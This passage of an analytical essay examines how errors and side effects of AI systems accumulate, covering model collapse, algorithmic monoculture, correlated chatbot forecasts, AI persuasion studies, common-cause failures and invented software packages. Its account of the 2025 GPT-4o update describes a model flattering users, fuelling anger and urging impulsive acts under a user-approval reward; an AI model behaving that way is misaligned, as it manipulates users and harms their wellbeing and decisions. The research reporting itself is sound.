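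Some errors cancel on average but cause permanent losses. This is a serious problem for the safety argument, which treats cancelling errors as harmless.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts real text. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34. When later generations trained on none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, it rose only slightly.

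### What if the original data stay?

New web pages usually join the old ones instead of replacing them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares what happens when newly generated data replace the old data and when they are added to it. The paper calculates the exact difference for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data that earlier models generated.

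Every generation adds some random noise. If each dataset replaces the last, all of this noise passes to the next model, so the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, batch i makes up only 1/i of the dataset when it arrives. Its noise shifts the model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. After n generations, the error is

$$\text{error}_n = \text{error}_1 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

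The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. In an intermediate case, each round discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic dataset, to match the size that accumulation would give.

| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger datasets | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Larger synthetic datasets slow the growth of the error, but only keeping the old data puts a limit on it.

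Experiments with neural networks mostly agreed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories. The error rose when synthetic stories replaced the originals, but it stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to the originals. In a test on pictures of faces, the error still rose with accumulated data, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. Rare details can therefore disappear even when the average error grows slowly.

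### Why the dispute continues

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

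Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic decline is unlikely if developers keep real data and continue to improve its quality. Their group overlaps with Gerstgrasser's, so this conclusion isn't independent. They do expect models to lose rare material, though they can't say how much or how quickly.

Their estimate of the timescale shows why both sides have a point. In the example of the repeatedly copied text, the expected time until one word takes over is proportional to the text's length multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With the amount of public text available today, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But rare words disappear much sooner. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A word that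 occurred five times should therefore vanish about 200,000 times sooner than one that occurred a million times. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that low-resource and marginalised communities will suffer most, because models lose the least common data first.

Keeping the original data doesn't always prevent collapse either. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that under standard smoothness conditions, models stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero, if each generation adds enough samples. They also construct cases without those conditions where the first model is excellent but the second has a fixed chance of failing badly, even with all the original data still in the training set. They believe neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately.

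Researchers still disagreed in 2026. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies the type of model behind many image generators. The output drifted steadily from the original when only 10% of the data in each round was fresh and the rest came from the latest model. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) instead kept everything from earlier rounds. They also assumed that developers can't tell real data from synthetic, which is more realistic than assuming perfect filters.

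For data that follow a bell curve, Turgeman and Tirer find an exact condition for the error to disappear eventually:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Here α_t is the synthetic share of the batch added in round t, n_t is the size of that batch, and N_{t+1} is the size of the whole dataset afterwards. Each term is the share of the whole dataset made up of real data added in that round, and the sum of these shares must grow without limit. Any fixed share of real data in each batch is enough. If the batches are all the same size, the real share can even shrink in proportion to 1/log t, but 1/√t is too fast.

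Even if every new batch is synthetic, the original data keep the expected squared error of the estimated average to at most twice its starting value. Fresh real data reduce the error, but this can be extremely slow. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the typical error takes about four times as many rounds. At 90% synthetic, Turgeman and Tirer's model implies about 1,000 times as many. In their experiments with an image generator, the effects of the share of real data were consistent with the theory.

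### When do errors die out?

A simple equation covers many of these cases. Let x_t be the accumulated error at step t, a the proportion of it that carries over to the next step, and e_t a new random error with a standard deviation of 1:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + e_t$$

The new errors are independent and have no bias, but the result depends heavily on a.

| Proportion carried over (a) | Typical error after 1,000 steps |
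|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 1.01 | 148,000 |

When a is 1, independence limits the growth but doesn't stop it, because old errors never fade. They fade only when a is below 1. This happens with negative feedback, in which an error leads to a correction in the opposite direction. For example, a developer who measures a feed's drift every month and reverses a tenth of it brings a down to 0.9. But if the developer overcorrects by reversing 201% of the drift each month, a becomes −1.01, and the error grows as fast as in the last row but switches direction each time.

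Negative feedback requires a reference point that the system hasn't shifted. Fresh human writing can serve as one for a language model, as residents' reports can for police software. But data that seem fresh may already reflect the system's influence. For example, a survey of people who have read a feed for a few years partly measures the feed's effect on their interests. Developers can try to remove a system's influence from its training data by cleaning the data or by watermarking output so that software can recognise it later. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) prove that such methods can work when a model's past output returns as training data, but that they fail under some conditions.

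A correction also comes too late if the error can't be reversed. The rare word from the example can be restored only if someone kept a copy of the original text. Developers can store training data for this purpose, but they can't store the opinions that readers would have held without a feed. The closest substitute is to give a randomly chosen group of users a chronological feed from the start and compare their opinions with everyone else's. Even this comparison will understate the drift if the group's friends use the ordinary feed and pass on what they read there.

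## What happens when one system's side effects reach millions of people?

Errors can add up across people as well as over time. If a hundred employers each misjudge applicants in their own way, an applicant wrongly rejected by one still has a chance with the others. If all hundred use the same software, the others will probably reject that applicant for the same reason. The employers then form a monoculture, in which a fault in one product affects everyone it assesses.

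### A better algorithm and worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a more accurate shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal conditions. People often compare monoculture in software to monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop because all the plants are alike, but that comparison only covers the danger from rare shocks.

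In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's algorithm, which gives every customer the same ranking.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose Ann is worth 10 to either of two firms, Ben 1 and Cal 0. A good ranking puts them in that order, and a bad one reverses it. Each firm's own ranking is good 80% of the time, independently of the other firm's. The algorithm's ranking is good 90% of the time. The table shows a firm's average gain.

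| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 5.14 | 4.77 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.77 | 5.00 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore use it, and each ends up with 5.00 instead of 5.14. When they share the algorithm, they miss Ann every time it makes a mistake, which is 10% of the time. They would miss her only 4% of the time if they ranked for themselves, because both would have to make a mistake.

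Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own judgement, that both firms will adopt, and that leaves both worse off, however accurate their own judgement is. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. The second is that the firm that chooses second does better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

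The losses in their numerical examples are small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, the total value of the people hired can fall by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average gain falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. With 15 candidates and certain kinds of error, a firm can do better by sharing a ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. Sharing also helps if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example with Ann, both firms gain if it is right at least 93% of the time.

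When the loss does occur, nobody has chosen it. The vendor sells accuracy and each firm makes a sensible choice, so the missed candidate is a side effect of their combined choices. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that such losses could be hard to notice because they can continue at a low level without any sudden shock.

### The same people rejected everywhere

A firm that misses Ann hires someone else, but Ann may be left without a job. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study the problem from her side. They use the term outcome homogenization for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker, and they measure it with a ratio:

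$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes were independent, 0.8% of good applicants would get three rejections. If all three used the same software and made the same mistakes, 20% would. H is the actual rate of triple rejection divided by the rate expected from independent mistakes, so it would be 1 in the first case and 25 in the second.

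Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that share components to fail the same people more often. They first tested shared training data, using loan and census records. In one experiment, one model predicted whether a borrower was a good risk and another whether the loan was large. They trained the two models on either the same people's records or different people's records from the same collection. Sharing the records usually raised H.

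The models' error rates were nearly identical in both conditions, so checking only accuracy would have shown almost no difference. Comparing racial groups would not have revealed much either. In the census data, H was clearly above 1 for individuals but close to 1 for groups.

The results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In one experiment, models had to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some were built on CLIP, a foundation model for images, while others were trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs. Contrary to the hypothesis, the models trained from scratch were the most likely to fail on the same photographs as one another. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these models had learned the quirks of one small collection, and that CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid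 this.

How developers adapted the foundation model also affected how often systems failed alike. In both the image and text experiments, systems that left the model unchanged and added only a simple final step failed alike more often than systems that adjusted all its settings. Counting the companies that use the same foundation model is therefore a poor way to measure the risk.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that rejection by every employer isn't always unjust, since some applicants must fail if there are fewer jobs than people. The harm is clearest when an applicant is qualified and a different system would have recognised it.

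### Can separate models fail separately?

An obvious remedy is for each company to train its own model. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, work out when this helps, assuming all the companies learn from the same data. They study the chance that every model misjudges the same person, and trace such failures to randomness in the data sample and in the training process.

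Training data may leave out rare cases. Suppose one good borrower in 1,000 has an unusual work history, and three banks train their models on the same 1,000 records. The chance that those records include nobody with such a history is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case all three models may reject every such borrower, and so may a fourth or fifth model trained on the same records. Getting the chance below 1% takes about 4,600 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data. They warn that running several models on the same records can give "false security".

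Other failures come from random choices during training, such as the settings a model starts with. If most starting points lead to the right decision about a borrower, several separately trained models are unlikely all to be wrong. Let q be the chance that one model misjudges the person, and let ρ be the chance that two models with the same random choices but different data samples disagree about them. For at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples, and provided that q is below one half, the chance that all k models fail is at most

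$$(2q+\sqrt{\rho})^k$$

With q at 5%, ρ at 1% and three models, the bound is 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. A training method that gives stable answers across different samples guarantees some variety across random choices. If changing the sample rarely changes the answer, most of the remaining errors must come from the random choices, which differ from one bank to the next.

Such stable methods need a lot of data, and dividing the records between the banks usually takes less. If each of t models trains on its own sample and has a chance q of failing a person, the probability that they all fail that person is only qᵗ. But each bank then has fewer records and a less accurate model. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile where joint failure would be very harmful, but their results are proofs about yes-or-no decisions, and real lenders haven't used them.

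### Three forecasters or one?

Monoculture can also affect beliefs if many people get advice from models that lean the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a preprint, tests this with 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. Each forecast's error is the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

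The three models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the formula for correlated errors, averaging all three is only as good as averaging about 1.2 independent models. Spiro gives 1.3, but that is the limit as the number of such models grows.

The correlation probably exaggerates how much the models' faults have in common, because some of it comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who give a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin will make the same error each time, so their errors will be perfectly correlated even though neither is biased. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence that they err in a common direction, and asking all three wouldn't remove that bias.

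To see whether the models' errors had spread to people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the launch, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but they had also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro controlled for the movement towards the truth, the crowd had moved only 0.23 points towards the models for every 10 points of difference between their forecasts, which could easily be chance.

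This null result is weak evidence. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so they have less reason than most people to defer to a chatbot. Spiro also calculated the models' pull from systems such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI didn't release until May 2024, but measured the crowd's later forecasts in early 2023. The test is therefore valid only if chatbots in early 2023 pulled in the same direction.

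Spiro also compared the errors across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, people already tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models do, with a correlation of 0.87. The resemblance later disappeared, but five areas are too few to show a real change. Spiro attributes the resemblance to the models learning their biases from human writing. If so, a chatbot's answers may confirm mistakes that its users were already inclined to make.

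### A chatbot that flattered its users

To judge a real side effect on this scale, we need to know how many people it reached, what harm anyone measured, whether anything selected for it, and how long it took to correct. OpenAI has answered some of these questions about an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using in April 2025.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though fewer may have used the new version during the few days it was available. OpenAI acknowledged risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health, but did not estimate in either account how many people were harmed.

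OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, within about five days of starting the release. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It is harder to say whether anything selected for the sycophancy. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI also tested the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response.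 Both the training and the decision to release the model therefore selected for users' approval.

Flattery was probably a means to that approval, which makes it an optimized effect, but its consequences in people's lives are by-products. For example, a user might resign from a good job after the model praises a bad business plan. The user rated the answer for how it felt at the time, so the model would have scored just as well if they had stayed in the job.

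Anger is a borderline case. Training selected it as a means if users preferred answers that made them angrier, but it was a by-product of agreement if they only liked being agreed with. OpenAI's accounts don't contain the evidence needed to tell which happened. The company wrote that qualities such as being supportive can have "unintended side effects", but that describes the company's intentions rather than what the training selected.

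The by-products had a direction because the flattery did, and the same flattery went to everyone. Calling the harm a side effect therefore gives little reassurance about its direction. The premise that side effects don't adapt to correction holds up much better. The model didn't switch to another form of flattery, and OpenAI still had the old version.

But the speed of the correction also depended on how obvious the problem was. OpenAI's checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy, and its trials with users hadn't revealed the problem. People noticed because the model's manner changed abruptly. If the change had been spread over a year of small updates, they might have got used to it. Restoring the old model also couldn't reverse anything users had done on the sycophantic model's advice.

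### A small share of a very large number

Even rare problems affect many people when a system has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, cites these estimates alongside the OpenAI chief executive's figure of 800 million weekly users. The news site The Decoder multiplies the estimated shares by that figure to estimate how many people are affected each week.

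| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added because some people show more than one of these signs. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change substantially and that its methods flag some people by mistake.

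When a condition is rare, even a very low rate of mistakes matters. Suppose 0.05% of users have symptoms of psychosis or mania, and the software detects 80% of them but also flags 0.03% of everyone else. It will then flag 0.07% of users, the same as OpenAI's estimate. Out of 800 million users, it will correctly identify 320,000, wrongly flag about 240,000 and miss 80,000.

More importantly, these figures measure how common these problems are among users, not how much harm ChatGPT causes. People experience psychosis and suicidal thoughts without chatbots, and some may turn to one because they are already in distress. ChatGPT could have made them worse, helped them or made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who didn't use it. If ChatGPT made 1% of the 560,000 worse, that would be 5,600 people a week, but we can't tell from OpenAI's estimates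 whether the actual share is 0%, 1% or 20%.

The company's figures on correcting the problem have the same limitation. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, compared in most cases with the version it had released that August. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. These are large improvements in what the model writes, but the figures don't measure how the people reading it fared.

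### What happens when a model is told to persuade?

Farquhar and colleagues suggested that political beliefs might be manipulable but stable, meaning deliberate effort can easily change them but activity aimed at something else seldom does.

There is now strong evidence that AI systems can manipulate people's political opinions, at least in the short term. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for assigned positions with 76,977 adults in the UK. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Afterward, people's agreement with the model's position was on average 9.4 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than in a control group. Among participants followed up a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

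*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports similar results from experiments in three countries, in which dialogues with an AI system shifted voters' preferences and part of the shift lasted more than a month.

Current models also persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, the AI systems raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

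In 2025, the researchers also measured the effect of further optimizing replies for persuasion. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This moved people by another 2.3 points with open models and only about 0.6 with the leading commercial ones. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and selection moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 1.7 times the average.

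A factor of 1.7 is far smaller than the factor of 100 by which an aimed push beats a random one in 10,000 dimensions. The researchers had told every model in these experiments which side to argue for, so each already had a direction, and further optimization helped only moderately. That makes beliefs look less like a puzzle box that opens only when someone presses exactly the right spots.

The way the models persuaded people supports this reading. The most effective instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. In 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI system write at the speed and length of a human debater, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. People seem to have been persuaded mainly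 by the amount of information supporting one side, which an assistant could supply without anyone telling it to persuade.

### By-products of persuasion

As a side effect, more persuasive models and instructions also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, to test whether the inaccuracy helped persuade people. The model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims did not add to persuasiveness once the researchers had controlled for the total number of claims. Falsehood seems to be a by-product of making as many claims as possible. It was still systematic, because the models that made more claims also got more of them wrong.

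Two versions of GPT-4o differed only in the later stages of their training, but the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's reasons for the changes aren't public. If it wasn't trying to make the model persuasive, the comparison suggests that ordinary product development increased persuasion by more than the researchers' deliberate selection did. But both versions had instructions to persuade, so the comparison shows a change in ability, which would affect users' beliefs only if the model pushed them toward a particular view.

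### Are political beliefs stable under an accidental slant?

None of these experiments tests stability directly, because every persuasive model was instructed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary exchanges with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views, but their own experiments don't measure the size of that shift. A direct test would give people an assistant with no instruction to persuade, let them use it for their own purposes, and compare their opinions with those of people who had used a differently trained assistant or no assistant. A similar test for feeds would use a comparison group with a chronological feed.

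There are reasons to expect some stability. More than half the effect of a persuasive conversation had faded after a month. Participants in the 2025 experiments were also paid, and it isn't clear that many people would otherwise choose to have long political discussions with an AI system. But an accidental slant could appear without such discussions, in answers to questions people already ask about their taxes, health or the news.

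Repetition can also make up for fading. Suppose an assistant shifts its users by 0.1 points a day and the effect fades at a constant rate, so that 40% remains after a month. The shift would level off at about 3.3 points, a third of the average effect of a deliberate attempt to persuade. If the 40% that remains after a month never fades, the shift would keep growing. The experiments followed up with people only once, so their results can't show which of these happens.

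Reach matters even more. A campaign that uses AI to move a million people by 9.4 points each produces a total shift of 9.4 million points. An assistant that accidentally moves 500 million people by 0.1 points each in the same direction produces a total shift of 50 million. That total depends heavily on the shared direction. If the assistant instead moved each person 0.1 points in a random direction, the total would typically be only about 2,200 points either way.

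Competing influences might keep people's political beliefs stable. But as more people rely on the same few assistants, those influences become scarcer, particularly if the assistants share biases, as the three forecasting models did.

Small slants are also hard to rule out. If people's answers vary by about 15 points for unrelated reasons, an experiment would need around 180,000 people in each of two groups for a difference of 0.1 points to be two standard errors from zero. That total of 360,000 is more than four times the number of people in all the 2025 persuasion experiments. A study with 5,000 people in each group could find no effect without ruling out a slant of half a point.

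## What happens when critical decisions depend on the same system?

A shared error can do the most damage in critical decisions, such as whether a reactor shuts down or which patients get extra care. Engineers rarely leave such a decision to one device. They add a second, so that a disaster requires both to fail. But the second device helps only if it fails for different reasons. Two backup generators that draw fuel from the same tank will both stop if the fuel is contaminated. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards. A hiring monoculture, in which many employers screen applicants with the same system, has the same weakness.

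The argument from random error also depends on safeguards being separate. If side effects occur at random, two separate safeguards should almost never miss the same one.

### What a shared cause costs

The nuclear industry has led the study of common-cause failures, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has concluded from operating experience that these failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable.

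The simplest way to calculate their effect is the beta-factor model, which a handbook from the NRC describes. Let Q be the chance that a safeguard fails when someone needs it, and let β be the share of those failures that come from a cause common to all the safeguards. Then

$$Q = (1-\beta)Q + \beta Q$$

The first part is the safeguard's own failures, and the second part disables every safeguard at once. Two safeguards therefore fail together with a probability of

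$$\beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2$$

Suppose each of the two safeguards fails once in 1,000 demands. If β is zero, both fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the first term alone is 0.1 × 0.001, or once in 10,000 demands, so both fail about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The table gives the chance that every safeguard fails.

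| Number of safeguards | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

With β at 0.1, a third safeguard adds almost nothing. Removing shared causes helps far more.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables everything. American nuclear plants have mostly replaced it with models that also count partial failures. In the alpha-factor model, which the NRC itself uses, α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the shares of failure events that disable exactly one, two or three components. A system that needs only one of its three components fails with a probability of

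$$(\alpha_1 Q)^3 + \tfrac{3}{2}(\alpha_1 Q)(\alpha_2 Q) + \alpha_3 Q$$

If the shares are 95%, 3% and 2%, and Q is again 0.001, the total is about 1 in 50,000. More than 99% of it comes from the last term, even though only one failure event in 50 disables all three components.

### Twenty-seven programs

Common causes of failure are harder to find in software because there is no shared physical part, such as a fuel tank, to inspect. In the 1970s, engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions together and taking a majority vote. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310, and Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. The approach assumes that teams working separately make different mistakes.

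Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

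The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed in about 700 of the million cases. Two or more programs failed in the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program failed in 323 cases, and a program from the other university also failed in all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed in the same case.

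The published counts also show how much a vote would have helped. Averaged over every possible group of three programs, at least two fail in the same case about 37 times in a million. A vote among three programs would therefore have reduced failures from about 700 in a million to 37, or slightly fewer, since two failed programs might give different wrong answers. This is a large improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million. In the beta-factor model, 37 failures in a million corresponds to a β of about 5%.

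About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, some students forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the second point can be either between the other two or at one end. One program with this fault failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. The students also named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest.

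Knight and Leveson suggest another explanation, which is that compilers and testing tend to catch unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, ordinary quality control makes each program more reliable but makes the programs' remaining failures more alike.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result covers one small program and doesn't show that writing multiple versions is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers complained that critics had made inaccurate statements. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that versions fail independently in the most reliable systems. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, a tester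 would need about three billion runs without a joint failure.

The question has become practical again because AI systems can write programs cheaply. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Kim and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, so those versions may share more of their mistakes than the students' programs did.

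### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A shared cause can also be a choice that everyone in an industry finds sensible. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so they use algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm is a machine-learning model built from past records to make predictions.

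The algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of their care. Suppose two people are equally ill, and one spends $10,000 a year on care while the other spends $7,000 because she can't easily get to a doctor. A perfect forecast of cost would rank her lower. In the United States, unequal access to care means that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

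At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. These shares measure selection for the programme, not how much anyone's health suffered.

The algorithm passed over Black patients as a side effect of predicting cost, although it was not rewarded for doing so. This bias consistently ran in one direction, like the radicalising effect of posts that a recommender chooses because they are interesting. More accurate cost predictions would not have removed the bias against Black patients.

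Doctors were a second safeguard, but they depended on the same score. The health system enrolled patients above the 97th percentile automatically and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. A patient who scored below the 55th percentile had to come to a doctor's attention some other way.

A second algorithm might not have helped either, because the industry's algorithms typically predicted cost. The industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. That figure covers all tools of this type, not just the people this algorithm harmed.

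### Debts from an average

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how one simple rule can produce the same error hundreds of thousands of times, although it involved no machine learning. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover overpayments from people on welfare. It relied heavily on income averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry's report.

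For example, suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year, loses the job, and claims benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads the income over all 26 fortnights of the year, so the student appears to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits, and therefore to owe money. People who claim benefits only while out of work can look overpaid under this method but never underpaid, so the errors don't cancel out.

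*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and quotes the Commission's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

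The scheme had safeguards, but they did not work reliably. Some vulnerable people were supposed to be exempt, but the markers on their files often lapsed, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes. Oversight agencies held several inquiries, and tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging. A tribunal could cancel the debt it was reviewing, but the scheme kept using averaging to produce others.

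It isn't clear that the false debts count as a side effect. A false debt, once paid, brought in as much money as a real one. If officials judged the scheme by the money it recovered, the errors would have made it look more successful and given officials a reason to keep it, even if nobody intended the errors.

### When the safeguard is the shared cause

In July 2024, a faulty update to security software from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers in many countries at once. The failure is a clear example of a common cause, although machine learning didn't cause it. A backup server gave no protection if it ran the same software and had received the same update. Nobody had to target airlines or hospitals for the failure to reach them, because they were already connected to the same source of updates.

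### Packages that don't exist

AI coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, a recent and well-documented problem in software infrastructure. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers usually install from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, instead of writing everything themselves.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) examined 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. These rates may be somewhat too high. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier methods overstated rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points because they counted built-in parts of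 the language as invented packages.

To test whether the errors were random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. So some of these errors are almost pure bias and others almost pure variance. Changing how the models sampled words didn't eliminate the errors, because for some prompts the invented name was the model's most likely answer.

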